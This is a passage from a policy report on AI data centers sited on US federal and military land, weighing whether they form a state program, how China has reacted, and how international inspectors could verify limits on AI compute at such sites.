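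The best evidence of state control comes from Ohio, where the federal government plans to own a share of the power plants. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide in July 2026 which company would get the electricity. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had approached him about the site. Under the terms reported then, the American and Japanese governments would share the income from power sales until Japan had recovered its investment, after which the American share would rise to 90 percent. A cabinet secretary who allocates 10 gigawatts influences which companies can train the largest models, even if the government never uses the chips.

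OpenAI signed for the southern Ohio campus in August. Local coverage described it as joining SB Energy, Nvidia and the Energy Department in the project (Shillcock 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, promoted the project in Cincinnati in October (Steffen 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

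How much Lutnick's opinion counted is not public, and the Journal relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic was courting the commerce secretary only months after the defense secretary had declared its Claude models a supply chain risk, which fits poorly with the idea of a unified state program.

### Evidence for a property deal

Private companies are supposed to pay for every data center on the list. In Ohio, Nvidia is guaranteeing part of OpenAI's rent under a restructured deal (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). In a national crash program, the government would normally carry that financial risk.

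The Air Force has been the clearest about its purpose. *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* (Mesch, 2025) reports that its first offer was for commercial rather than military use, although the Air Force may buy some services. A government that needed the computing would have reserved some of it for itself. No company bid at Arnold, and there was no public sign that the Air Force then improved the terms or offered to build the data center itself. The Energy Department turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge, the site that Bradburne had tied to "Manhattan Project 2.0."

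Officials also had ordinary reasons for using federal land, such as a wish to "overcome growing local opposition," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

Some official documents support both views. The government's 2025 request to companies about Davis-Monthan, *Commercial Data Center RFI*, cites the president's "critical national defense and domestic objectives" and offers up to 620 acres for a data center "for commercial use." In April 2026 the Air Force announced steps to "potentially build and operate" data centers in Alaska (*DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*). Taken literally, that wording means the military would run them, although the developers are supposed to.

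The Army is harder to classify because it wants computing capacity as rent and prefers campuses built for Top Secret work. It chose Carlyle and CyrusOne as the armed forces faced a growing need for AI computing, according to Bloomberg's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). *AI Data Centers on Military Bases Signal Upgraded Missions* (2026), published by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, calls the bases' data centers "the backbone" of future military missions. That description overstates the Air Force's plans, but a foreign analyst may not distinguish between the two services.

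Corporate involvement alone proves little, because the original Manhattan Project also depended on companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and a division of Union Carbide ran K-25 at Oak Ridge. But the government paid for and owned those plants, and DuPont took a fee of one dollar. Today the developers raise the money, own the buildings and find the customers. An analyst should therefore give more weight to who pays for and owns a project than to what officials call it.

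A rough calculation shows how a rival government could learn more from a failed site offering than from official rhetoric. Suppose an analyst is 30 percent confident that federal siting is a state program rather than a property deal. Officials would invoke the Manhattan Project 80 percent of the time if it were a state program and 50 percent of the time if it were not, because politicians use the phrase freely. Hearing it raises the analyst's confidence to about 41 percent. The analyst then learns that a base drew no bids and the government let the matter drop. If that would happen 5 percent of the time under a state program and 30 percent of the time under a property deal, confidence falls to about 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but any analyst who thinks officials would use such rhetoric either way will get a similar pattern.

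### What Chinese and Russian commentators have said

There is very little public comment from China about these sites, and no known statement by a Chinese official. There is no known comment from Russian officials, state media or scholars either.

The official Chinese remark closest to this subject is about hacking. In March 2026, a Shenzhen TV reporter asked about reports that the Pentagon was discussing automated reconnaissance of China's power grids with leading AI companies. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace," according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), but did not mention data centers or federal land. Still, Chinese officials who already connect American AI companies with military operations may be slower to accept that a company's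 campus on an Army base is purely commercial.

The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn covered the Carlyle and CyrusOne leases in August 2026 in Li Jia's *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power"), which drew on the Financial Times. Li focused on investor concerns, such as water shortages in El Paso, but also wrote that the Army's long-term aim was to combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and power plants on one campus. According to Li, developers pay nothing for the land and the military gets computing in return. That description makes the deal look more like state procurement than it is, because American law requires at least fair market value for the land. The article is a journalist's summary of Western reporting and does not represent an official view.

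Chinese scholars have written more about the Genesis Mission, and they disagree about the comparison with the Manhattan Project. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, called the mission "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project." In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), Li Yan had no doubt that the mission was aimed at China, but he thought the Manhattan label "little more than a political rallying point." He directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with long-standing ties to China's main intelligence ministry. He argued that the bomb was a single engineering problem that a secret wartime project could solve, whereas AI advances through many companies and countries at once. He also doubted that Washington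 could keep the mission going, because the administration was cutting research budgets, power was short, and agencies, laboratories and companies would be reluctant to share data.

A third scholar described something between a state program and a property deal. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote in a collection from Tsinghua University, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that the American path to AGI is centered on models. The government plans, funds basic research and regulates safety, while a few large companies do the technical work. This is probably the most accurate of the published Chinese descriptions. Yet Lu also merged a president's order and a private investment into one national plan, writing that a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure used the "Stargate" project to build giant data centers. Biden issued that order, and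 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a private venture, a week later with Trump beside them.

The sharpest Chinese comments have been about possible US attacks on China's data centers. In September 2026 Chinese media reported on a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study's lead author, former White House official Jacob Stokes, wanted the Pentagon and other agencies to assess what intelligence they would need to strike data centers that train Chinese AGI, according to Kankan News' *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026). The news site Guancha put the words "extremely reckless" in its headline, *"鲁莽至极"，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026).

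Hu Xijin, the retired editor of the state-run tabloid Global Times, argued in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) that China should treat a US strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He wrote that China should then hit American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and also targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. Hu stressed that he was writing as a private citizen and that officials do not discuss such scenarios in public. He did not name any American site, but a planner who took his advice would find some of the most valuable data centers on Army bases, which are lawful military targets.

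Chinese outlets had already linked data centers with the US military because of the war in the Gulf. In August the state-run China News Service asked in a headline whether American-owned data centers were the US military's vulnerable spot (*伊朗屡次打击美资数据中心，后者竟是美军"七寸"？*, 2026). China.com's *专家：数据中心正在成为导弹的靶子 数字心脏暴露风险* (2026) described them as the US military's digital lifeline. Both articles concern Amazon's commercial buildings, which were not on military bases.

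Americans make similar guesses about China. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) maps Chinese AI data centers and links them to "military ambitions." The essay *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* starts from reports of a 1,500-acre military complex with signs of underground construction. It suggests that the complex could hide an AGI data center, because its official purpose would explain the guards, but offers no direct evidence of one. A Chinese analyst could use the same reasoning to make a stronger case about Fort Bliss, because the Army has announced a data center there.

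### What a foreign intelligence service could see

Much of the information about these projects is public. Commercial satellites show when crews clear land (as they did in Ohio), pour foundations and install cooling equipment. Power is just as hard to hide, because a gas plant needs permits, turbines and a pipeline. The plant's size also limits the number of chips it can supply. Nvidia expects the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio to power about 1.5 million chips, or 2.8 kilowatts per chip. An observer could therefore estimate that the first 800 megawatts will power roughly 280,000.

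Federal siting creates more paperwork than a private deal. The government publishes solicitations, maps, environmental notices and the names of the companies it selects. An analyst in Beijing could learn the Ohio campus's developer, main tenant, chip supplier and opening date from these documents and the companies' filings.

A base fence does little to hide a data center. In November China.com's *美媒担忧：大数据正在"出卖"美军* (2026) discussed how Iran, with limited reconnaissance of its own, had found precise targets inside American bases. According to its headline, American media worry that "big data" is giving the US military away.

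Nobody can tell from a satellite image which models the chips are running, or for whom. A large training run makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, so someone with detailed power measurements might detect one. Those measurements would not show whether the model was a chatbot or a tool for designing weapons. At Fort Bliss, a hall that processes soldiers' pay would look the same from outside as one that selects targets. A spy would need a source inside the company or access to its network to learn what the chips were being used for.

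The facts that would best distinguish a state program from a property deal are missing. Companies might own the whole campus while the government uses most of it under classified contracts, or the government might own the land and use none of the campus. The government also becomes less open as projects advance. The Army published the acreage at Fort Bliss before it chose Carlyle, but it has not published its own share of the computing.

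### What a rival might do about it

Suppose a successful American state program would cost a rival 100 units of whatever it values, and that each possible response would prevent the whole loss. A response is then worth its cost only if the rival thinks a state program is likely enough:

required confidence = cost of the response ÷ loss it prevents

| Response | Assumed cost | Confidence in a state program needed |
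|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 5 | 5% |
| Covert sabotage | 20 | 20% |
| Missile strike | 60 | 60% |

An analyst who was 10 percent confident would recommend a matching program but not an attack. At 25 percent, sabotage would also seem worthwhile. Because no response is certain to work, the real thresholds are higher, but their order would probably stay the same. Loose talk about a Manhattan Project is therefore more likely to start an arms race than to provoke an air strike.

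Sabotaging a federal site could set back the whole American program if Washington were concentrating a national effort on a few sites. If Washington is only leasing land to companies, wrecking OpenAI's campus would hurt OpenAI, but Anthropic, Google and Meta would continue elsewhere. A rival that feared superintelligence from any American company, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) supposes, would still have a motive to attack, whoever owned the land. So would a rival that mainly wanted to punish the United States, as Iran may have wanted to do in the Gulf.

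China plans to spend about $295 billion on data centers over five years, with state-owned companies operating most of them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *China Pours More Fuel On The AI Arms Race Fire*, which cites Bloomberg. A Chinese official used to that arrangement might assume that American data centers on government land also serve the state.

If China's leaders believe the United States is running a state AI program, they could change what they use their own data centers for. Lu wrote that China's strategy documents do not name AGI as a goal and that its policy emphasizes spreading AI through industry. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to shift spending toward a race for the most capable model could cite the Fudan scholars' description of an American national mobilization. The American commission made a similar argument in 2024, when it cited competition with China as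 a reason for a crash program.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold official talks on AI. If the campuses belonged to a state program, Washington could promise limits on its own behalf, but it would be negotiating about secret work. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, another contributor to the collection, wrote that neither government can be very open about nuclear and other strategic weapons in the near term, and advised them to cooperate first on less sensitive subjects. It would be hard to treat a data center beside a tritium plant as one of those subjects.

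If the leases are property deals, Chinese negotiators would instead ask whether Washington can bind the companies. Regulation or lease conditions could do that.

Some measures would help under either view. Qi Haotian of Peking University suggested in the same collection that the two governments agree on a short form to exchange after a dangerous AI incident. It would give the time, the sector affected, how confident the government was about the cause, any sign of disguise, and what it had done to contain the problem. Qi wanted the governments to use these exchanges to establish what had happened without assigning blame. After an unexplained fire at a campus on an Army base, Washington could use the form to tell Beijing whether it suspected an attack, without explaining what the computers were for.

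### What Washington could publish

The United States could make the property-deal view easier to believe by publishing more about the terms:

- the leases, including the clauses on revocation and national emergencies
- the Army's share of the computing at Fort Bliss and Dugway, and the total that government customers buy at each site
- the rules for allocating the Ohio electricity, and the commerce secretary's part in applying them
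- a statement of whether the Genesis Mission will use any of the leased campuses

Officials could also stop calling the leases a Manhattan Project, which would require no spending, but they would have trouble persuading the president to tone down his own language. On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS! We are leading China" (Our Public Lands & Waters, 2026, *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands*). He was attacking opponents of data centers, but foreign governments also read his posts.

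A suspicious rival would have good reasons to doubt the documents. Governments have used commercial cover before, as when the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine in 1974 with a ship that was supposedly mining the seabed for the businessman Howard Hughes. Washington could also publish accurate leases that leave out a classified contract. Even true statements could later become false, because in an emergency the government could use priority orders to claim computing on any land, federal or private.

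Chinese analysts could give more weight to evidence from people with something to lose than to a press release. SB Energy's executives risk prosecution if they lie to American securities regulators. Japan's state-owned lender and private banks will want to know who really controls the Ohio power plants before they lend billions of dollars more. A foreign company renting part of a campus would notice if the military took over the rest. Beijing might not consider a Japanese bank neutral, however.

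These sources could show who pays for and owns the data centers, but not what the chips compute. Checking that would require the United States to let someone inside, which at Savannah River would mean admitting them to a nuclear weapons site.

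## International inspection of compute on restricted sites

Nobody can tell from outside what a data center's chips are computing, so an international limit on AI training would need inspectors, or instruments that both sides trust, inside the largest data centers. A state that complied could fall behind a rival that cheated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, argues that governments may therefore refuse such agreements unless they can check compliance.

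The United States and China are talking about AI but have not agreed to limit it. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence," the leaders' preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the United States would reject "a globalist scheme of control." In November President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work.

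### What inspectors would have to see

Inspectors would need to confirm that a developer's declared training runs happened as described, that its data centers did no other large runs, and that it had no hidden data centers. Much of this work needs people on site only some of the time.

| What inspectors need to know | How they could check | Need for people on site |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Compare serial numbers with a declared list | At every count |
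| Whether the building has hidden rooms | Compare it with the plans during construction | Several visits |
| Total computing done | Power meters and other sensors | To install and examine the devices |
| Data moving between chips, or in and out of the building | Devices on the network cables | To install and examine the devices |
| What a training run did | Repeat random parts of it on trusted chips | Little, if the trusted chips are elsewhere |
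| Whether other data centers exist | Satellites, spies, whistleblowers and chip sales records | Only to visit a suspected site |

Counting chips is the simplest check. For export-control inspections, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that inspectors compare serial numbers with government records and check the credentials of everyone who guides them. In one case, a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection.

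Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If they choose chips at random, the number they need is:

sample size = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips missing or swapped)

The planned Paducah campus, with about 1.2 gigawatts of computing, could hold roughly 430,000 chips at 2.8 kilowatts each. To be 99 percent sure of finding a problem that affected 1 percent of the chips, inspectors would need to check about 460. If only 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 2,000, and a small team could still do that in a few days.

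Power meters would let inspectors estimate how hard the chips were working between visits. If a developer hid a large training run among its declared work, the chips would use more electricity than that work required, or the declared work would seem unusually slow. But the estimates are imprecise. If they were off by 5 percent at Paducah, inspectors could miss 60 megawatts of activity, or about 21,000 chips. That would be enough to train a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, within weeks.

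Inspectors could check a declared training run by asking the developer for copies of the model saved at several points. They would repeat the steps between two of those points on chips they trusted and see whether they got nearly the same result. A developer might be able to fake records that pass this test, and Baker and colleagues expect the technical checks to remain vulnerable to cheating until researchers make substantial progress.

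Even a perfect record of the computing would not prove that a model was safe. Nuclear inspectors measure physical properties that experts on both sides can verify, but no comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A treaty could more easily limit the amount of computing than the danger of the resulting model.

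On-site inspection is the most practical tool available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as ready to use, though it takes many people and leaves gaps between visits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors. They think governments could control known data centers, and that hidden ones are the bigger problem. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, but smaller ones look much like ordinary buildings.

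### What keeps inspectors out

Secrecy law is the main obstacle to international inspection at a weapons site. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, and officials normally share it only with people who have a clearance and need it for their work. Since April 2025, another law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic parts of weapons laboratories and production plants unless the government grants a waiver. A Chinese inspector would probably need a waiver to visit a data center at Savannah River, even one ten miles from the tritium plant.

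On a military base, foreign visitors usually need the commander's approval and an escort. Drone restrictions over the Savannah River and Idaho sites would also keep inspectors from freely flying drones to look for waste heat from undeclared buildings.

Secrecy would also weaken checks that depend on employees. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews among the easiest methods to start quickly. A technician at a commercial data center who talked to inspectors would risk losing their job. A technician with a security clearance might also risk prosecution, and would have trouble judging which facts were safe to mention.

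The AI company would have its own reason to refuse inspectors, since someone near its servers might try to steal model weights. Baker and colleagues suggest escorting inspectors, as hosts do during arms control inspections, and keeping monitoring devices off the internet so that nobody can use them to send out data or sabotage the chips.

Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and other national intelligence, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

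### Atomic agency inspectors at Savannah River and Oak Ridge

The United States has nevertheless let foreign inspectors into its nuclear weapons sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, monitors surplus plutonium at Savannah River in a closed reactor building called K-Area. The government and the agency began negotiating the arrangement in 2002.

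*How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact* (Hasty, Butler and colleagues, 2020) describes IAEA inspections of stored plutonium. Inspectors checked the inventory every year, measuring gamma rays from an average of 12 drums and neutrons from an average of 14. Between visits, they relied on more than 250 electronic seals that would show if anyone had reached the plutonium.

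The visits to K-Area stopped operations in some areas while inspectors were inside, and workers received radiation doses when they moved heavy stacks of drums for measurement. In one year, 73 seals failed or ran low on battery and had to be replaced. Hasty and colleagues proposed measuring fewer drums and sending encrypted readings to inspectors outside the protected area. The same approach would suit a data center because power readings are much easier to transmit than plutonium measurements.

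By 2020 the IAEA was monitoring 2.8 metric tons at K-Area, less than 5 percent of the 61.9 tons that the United States had declared surplus to its weapons needs. In 2016 the government began consulting the agency about monitoring six more tons, according to the Department of Energy's *United States Commits to IAEA Monitoring*. Officials later hoped to include up to 40 tons but were still negotiating the procedures in May 2024, according to Allender, Maxted and Gardner's *Declarations, Verification, and Disposition Tracking* (2024).

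In September 1994, the International Atomic Energy Agency began monitoring about 10 tons of surplus highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 weapons plant in Oak Ridge, about 6 percent of the 174 tons that President Bill Clinton declared surplus. Y-12 kept making warhead parts while inspectors checked the surplus material in storage.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspections at US nuclear sites rest mainly on a safeguards agreement that took effect in 1980. The United States, as a recognized nuclear weapons state, voluntarily offered its nuclear facilities for inspection, except those with "direct national security significance." It gives the agency a list of eligible facilities and can remove any of them. K-Area could be listed, even though it is inside a weapons site, because the plutonium there was no longer meant for weapons. The tritium plant is off limits to inspectors because it still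 serves the arsenal.

An AI treaty could likewise set access by activity, so that inspectors would visit the data center and stay away from the tritium plant. But if negotiators copied the exclusion carelessly, either country could escape the treaty's limit by declaring that a data center on one of its bases had national security significance.

From 1996 to 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency worked with the United States and Russia on ways to measure plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing weapon secrets. Engineers designed instruments that would examine a closed container and show only whether its contents met an agreed standard. The project ended without a working inspection agreement. An AI inspection could use the same principle, with software that examined training records and reported to inspectors only whether the developer had complied.

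### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for inspecting sites that hold unrelated secrets. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site where it suspects a violation. The inspected country must admit the team but can hide things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, a practice called managed access.

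The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows hosts to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and choose the gates inspectors use. Hosts may also offer access to a random selection of buildings instead of all of them. In return, they must make every reasonable effort to show that anything they hide is unrelated to the suspected violation.

The inspection team cannot include anyone from the requesting country or the inspected country, though the requesting country may propose an observer. A similar rule for AI would let inspectors from countries such as Brazil or Switzerland check an American campus for China, although the Americans might still worry about what the inspectors told Beijing.

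Inspection teams can photograph traffic leaving the site and inspect outgoing cargo vehicles, but not employees' cars. This monitoring suits bulky chemical munitions better than AI chips, because someone could leave with a few chips in a car. A data center could not quickly move thousands of server racks, though, since each weighs more than a ton.

The time limits for admitting inspectors are also too long for an AI treaty. The host may have only 12 hours' notice before inspectors land, but it can then wait up to 108 hours to let them in. In those five days a laboratory could stop a forbidden training run, copy the weights and erase the logs. If the country has already declared the facility, inspectors could be inside within about 39 hours of the notice. Declaring the data center in advance would therefore help, but only continuous monitoring would reliably catch a run that was already under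 way.

No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection, a step that Greengarden (2020) called "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, so China could not count on a similar AI treaty to give it access to an American base.

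Routine inspections under the same treaty worked much better. For years, international inspectors watched the US Army destroy chemical weapons at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, a depot near Tooele in Utah, and Blue Grass in Kentucky, where the work ended only in July 2023. All three sites are on the Army's November list, and local staff may still remember how to host foreign inspectors without showing them everything.

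### New START inspectors on nuclear bases

The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, let inspectors onto active nuclear bases. Each country could make up to 18 visits a year, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. By early 2021 the two countries had made 328 visits in total, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

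A Russian team gave at least 32 hours' notice of its visit and named the base only after landing in the United States. At a missile base, the Americans told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Crews had covered the warheads to hide their design, so the inspectors could check the number but learned little else.

Inspectors could count chips in much the same way. They would name a few racks at random and read the serial numbers while technicians kept the screens dark and covered unrelated equipment. The inspectors would need to choose the racks themselves, because a developer that knew the selection in advance could prepare those racks.

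The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and could not agree on how to resume them. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, citing a treaty clause on temporary exemptions, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia also complained that its inspectors had trouble getting visas, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, though American officials disputed that sanctions prevented them from traveling. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. It expired in February 2026, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*.

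When the pandemic interrupted on-site inspections, the United States and Russia kept exchanging data and watching each other by satellite. An AI agreement that relied only on visits could lose all its evidence in a similar interruption. Meters that kept transmitting would still provide some evidence, and a sudden loss of their signal would be a warning.

### A data center with its own gate

The safest way to inspect compute beside a weapons plant or runway would be to separate it from its neighbor before construction. The arrangement could work like this:

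1. The developer puts its own fence around the data center, with a gate on the side facing a public road. The site has its own power lines and fiber-optic cables.
2. Inspectors visit during construction to look for hidden rooms and for cables running to other buildings.
3. All chips enter and leave through one gate, where inspectors record their serial numbers. Cameras that both governments trust watch the gate and the racks.
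4. Meters on every power line, including those from the developer's own plant, send encrypted readings to both governments.
5. A device on the outside fiber link records a short digital fingerprint of the traffic. Inspectors can later compare it with the developer's logs without having kept the traffic itself.
6. A few trusted computers in a locked room repeat parts of declared training runs and report only whether the results match.
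7. Inspectors come several times a year, sometimes at short notice. Escorts drive them from an agreed airport along a fixed route, in a vehicle with covered windows if necessary.

Joint control of the gate is probably the easiest part to set up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible within two years, partly because data centers already have fences and cameras. It also cites an earlier nuclear treaty as precedent. Under that treaty, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gate of a missile plant in Magna, Utah, from 1988 to 2001, looking for vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile. At a data center, guards would also have to search bags and cars, or rely on the cameras above the racks.

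The fingerprinting device is less mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data center and the outside world. These recordings would provide raw evidence for other checks but could not reveal undeclared chips.

A rival would learn the campus's size, the types of chips, the building layout and the daily pattern of power use from inspections. It might work out from the power use when a laboratory had started a major training run. The governments could hide some of this by delaying the power readings or sending hourly averages, though less detail would make cheating easier. Inspectors might also see aircraft from the parking lot or notice how guards worked, so the approach road and the side facing the runway would need screening.

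Inspectors would not see the model weights, the customers' data or the work of the neighboring base or weapons plant. Separate power lines matter for secrecy as well as safety, because a rival could learn from a shared meter how much electricity the base or plant was using.

The design would not show whether the government had more compute elsewhere on the same base. Inspectors could ask to visit a suspicious building, but that is where the commander would have the strongest grounds to refuse. A military section inside the campus would cause a similar problem. If the Army took 5 percent of a 3-gigawatt campus at Fort Bliss and kept inspectors out, it could run more than 50,000 chips unobserved. Inspectors could at least meter that section separately and count its chips before the Army moved in.

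Paducah is the best fit for international inspection among the present sites because no warhead work would be nearby and one federal lease could cover the whole campus. If the new enrichment plant opens, a separate road and fence could keep inspectors away from its equipment.

The Ohio campus would be more important to inspect because OpenAI plans to train frontier models there. The federal lease would cover only a small part of the campus, but inspectors could reach the rest without entering the old uranium plant. Savannah River would work if Amentum accepted a distant plot near the boundary. Edwards has suitable land along its fence, but its new aircraft would be hard to hide. Clear Space Force Station is the worst choice because of its missile-warning radar.

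### Whether federal land makes inspection easier

The strongest reason to think federal land makes inspection harder is that data centers there would sit near sensitive military or nuclear facilities. A private campus in Texas would have only a company's secrets to protect, but at Savannah River, officials responsible for the tritium plant would have to approve every road, visitor and instrument, and any of them could delay a visit by citing security. China would probably demand the same right to delay visits to its own military sites. If both countries put their largest campuses on bases, the most worrying compute could get the weakest inspections under an agreement.

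The case for federal land rests on the government's power as landlord. On private property, the Fourth Amendment protects against unreasonable searches, so inspectors would generally need the owner's consent or a warrant. For this reason, the 1998 law on chemical weapons inspections requires officials to seek a warrant if the owner refuses. A federal lease could include the tenant's consent to inspections years in advance, and the government already controls the surrounding land and roads.

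No published lease offer is known to provide for foreign inspectors. When the Department of Energy issued its request for information in April 2025, it had not yet developed lease terms and planned to give bidders details about site access restrictions later. A useful clause would require the tenant to admit inspectors under any agreement the United States joined, leave room for meters and cameras, and put the same duties in its contracts with cloud companies and AI laboratories. Without that last requirement, the government could admit inspectors to the site, but the owner of the chips could still refuse them access to the racks.

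Consent from private companies is easier to get than this argument assumes. OpenAI could sign an inspection agreement for its buildings in Ohio, and Congress could require one from every large data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that American meat plants already need government inspectors present to slaughter animals. The legal advantage of federal land is therefore mostly speed, while nearby weapons work could remain an obstacle to inspection for as long as the campus operates.

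Federal land probably makes inspection easier at Paducah, where the government controls the whole site and has little left to hide. It probably makes inspection harder at Savannah River, Clear and Edwards, unless the data center is far from the sensitive work. The difference could matter even if the present administration never accepts foreign inspectors, because a 50-year lease would outlast it. An inspection clause that took effect only if the United States joined an agreement would commit the government to nothing now. Adding the clause after the lease was signed would require the consent of the tenant and probably of its lenders.
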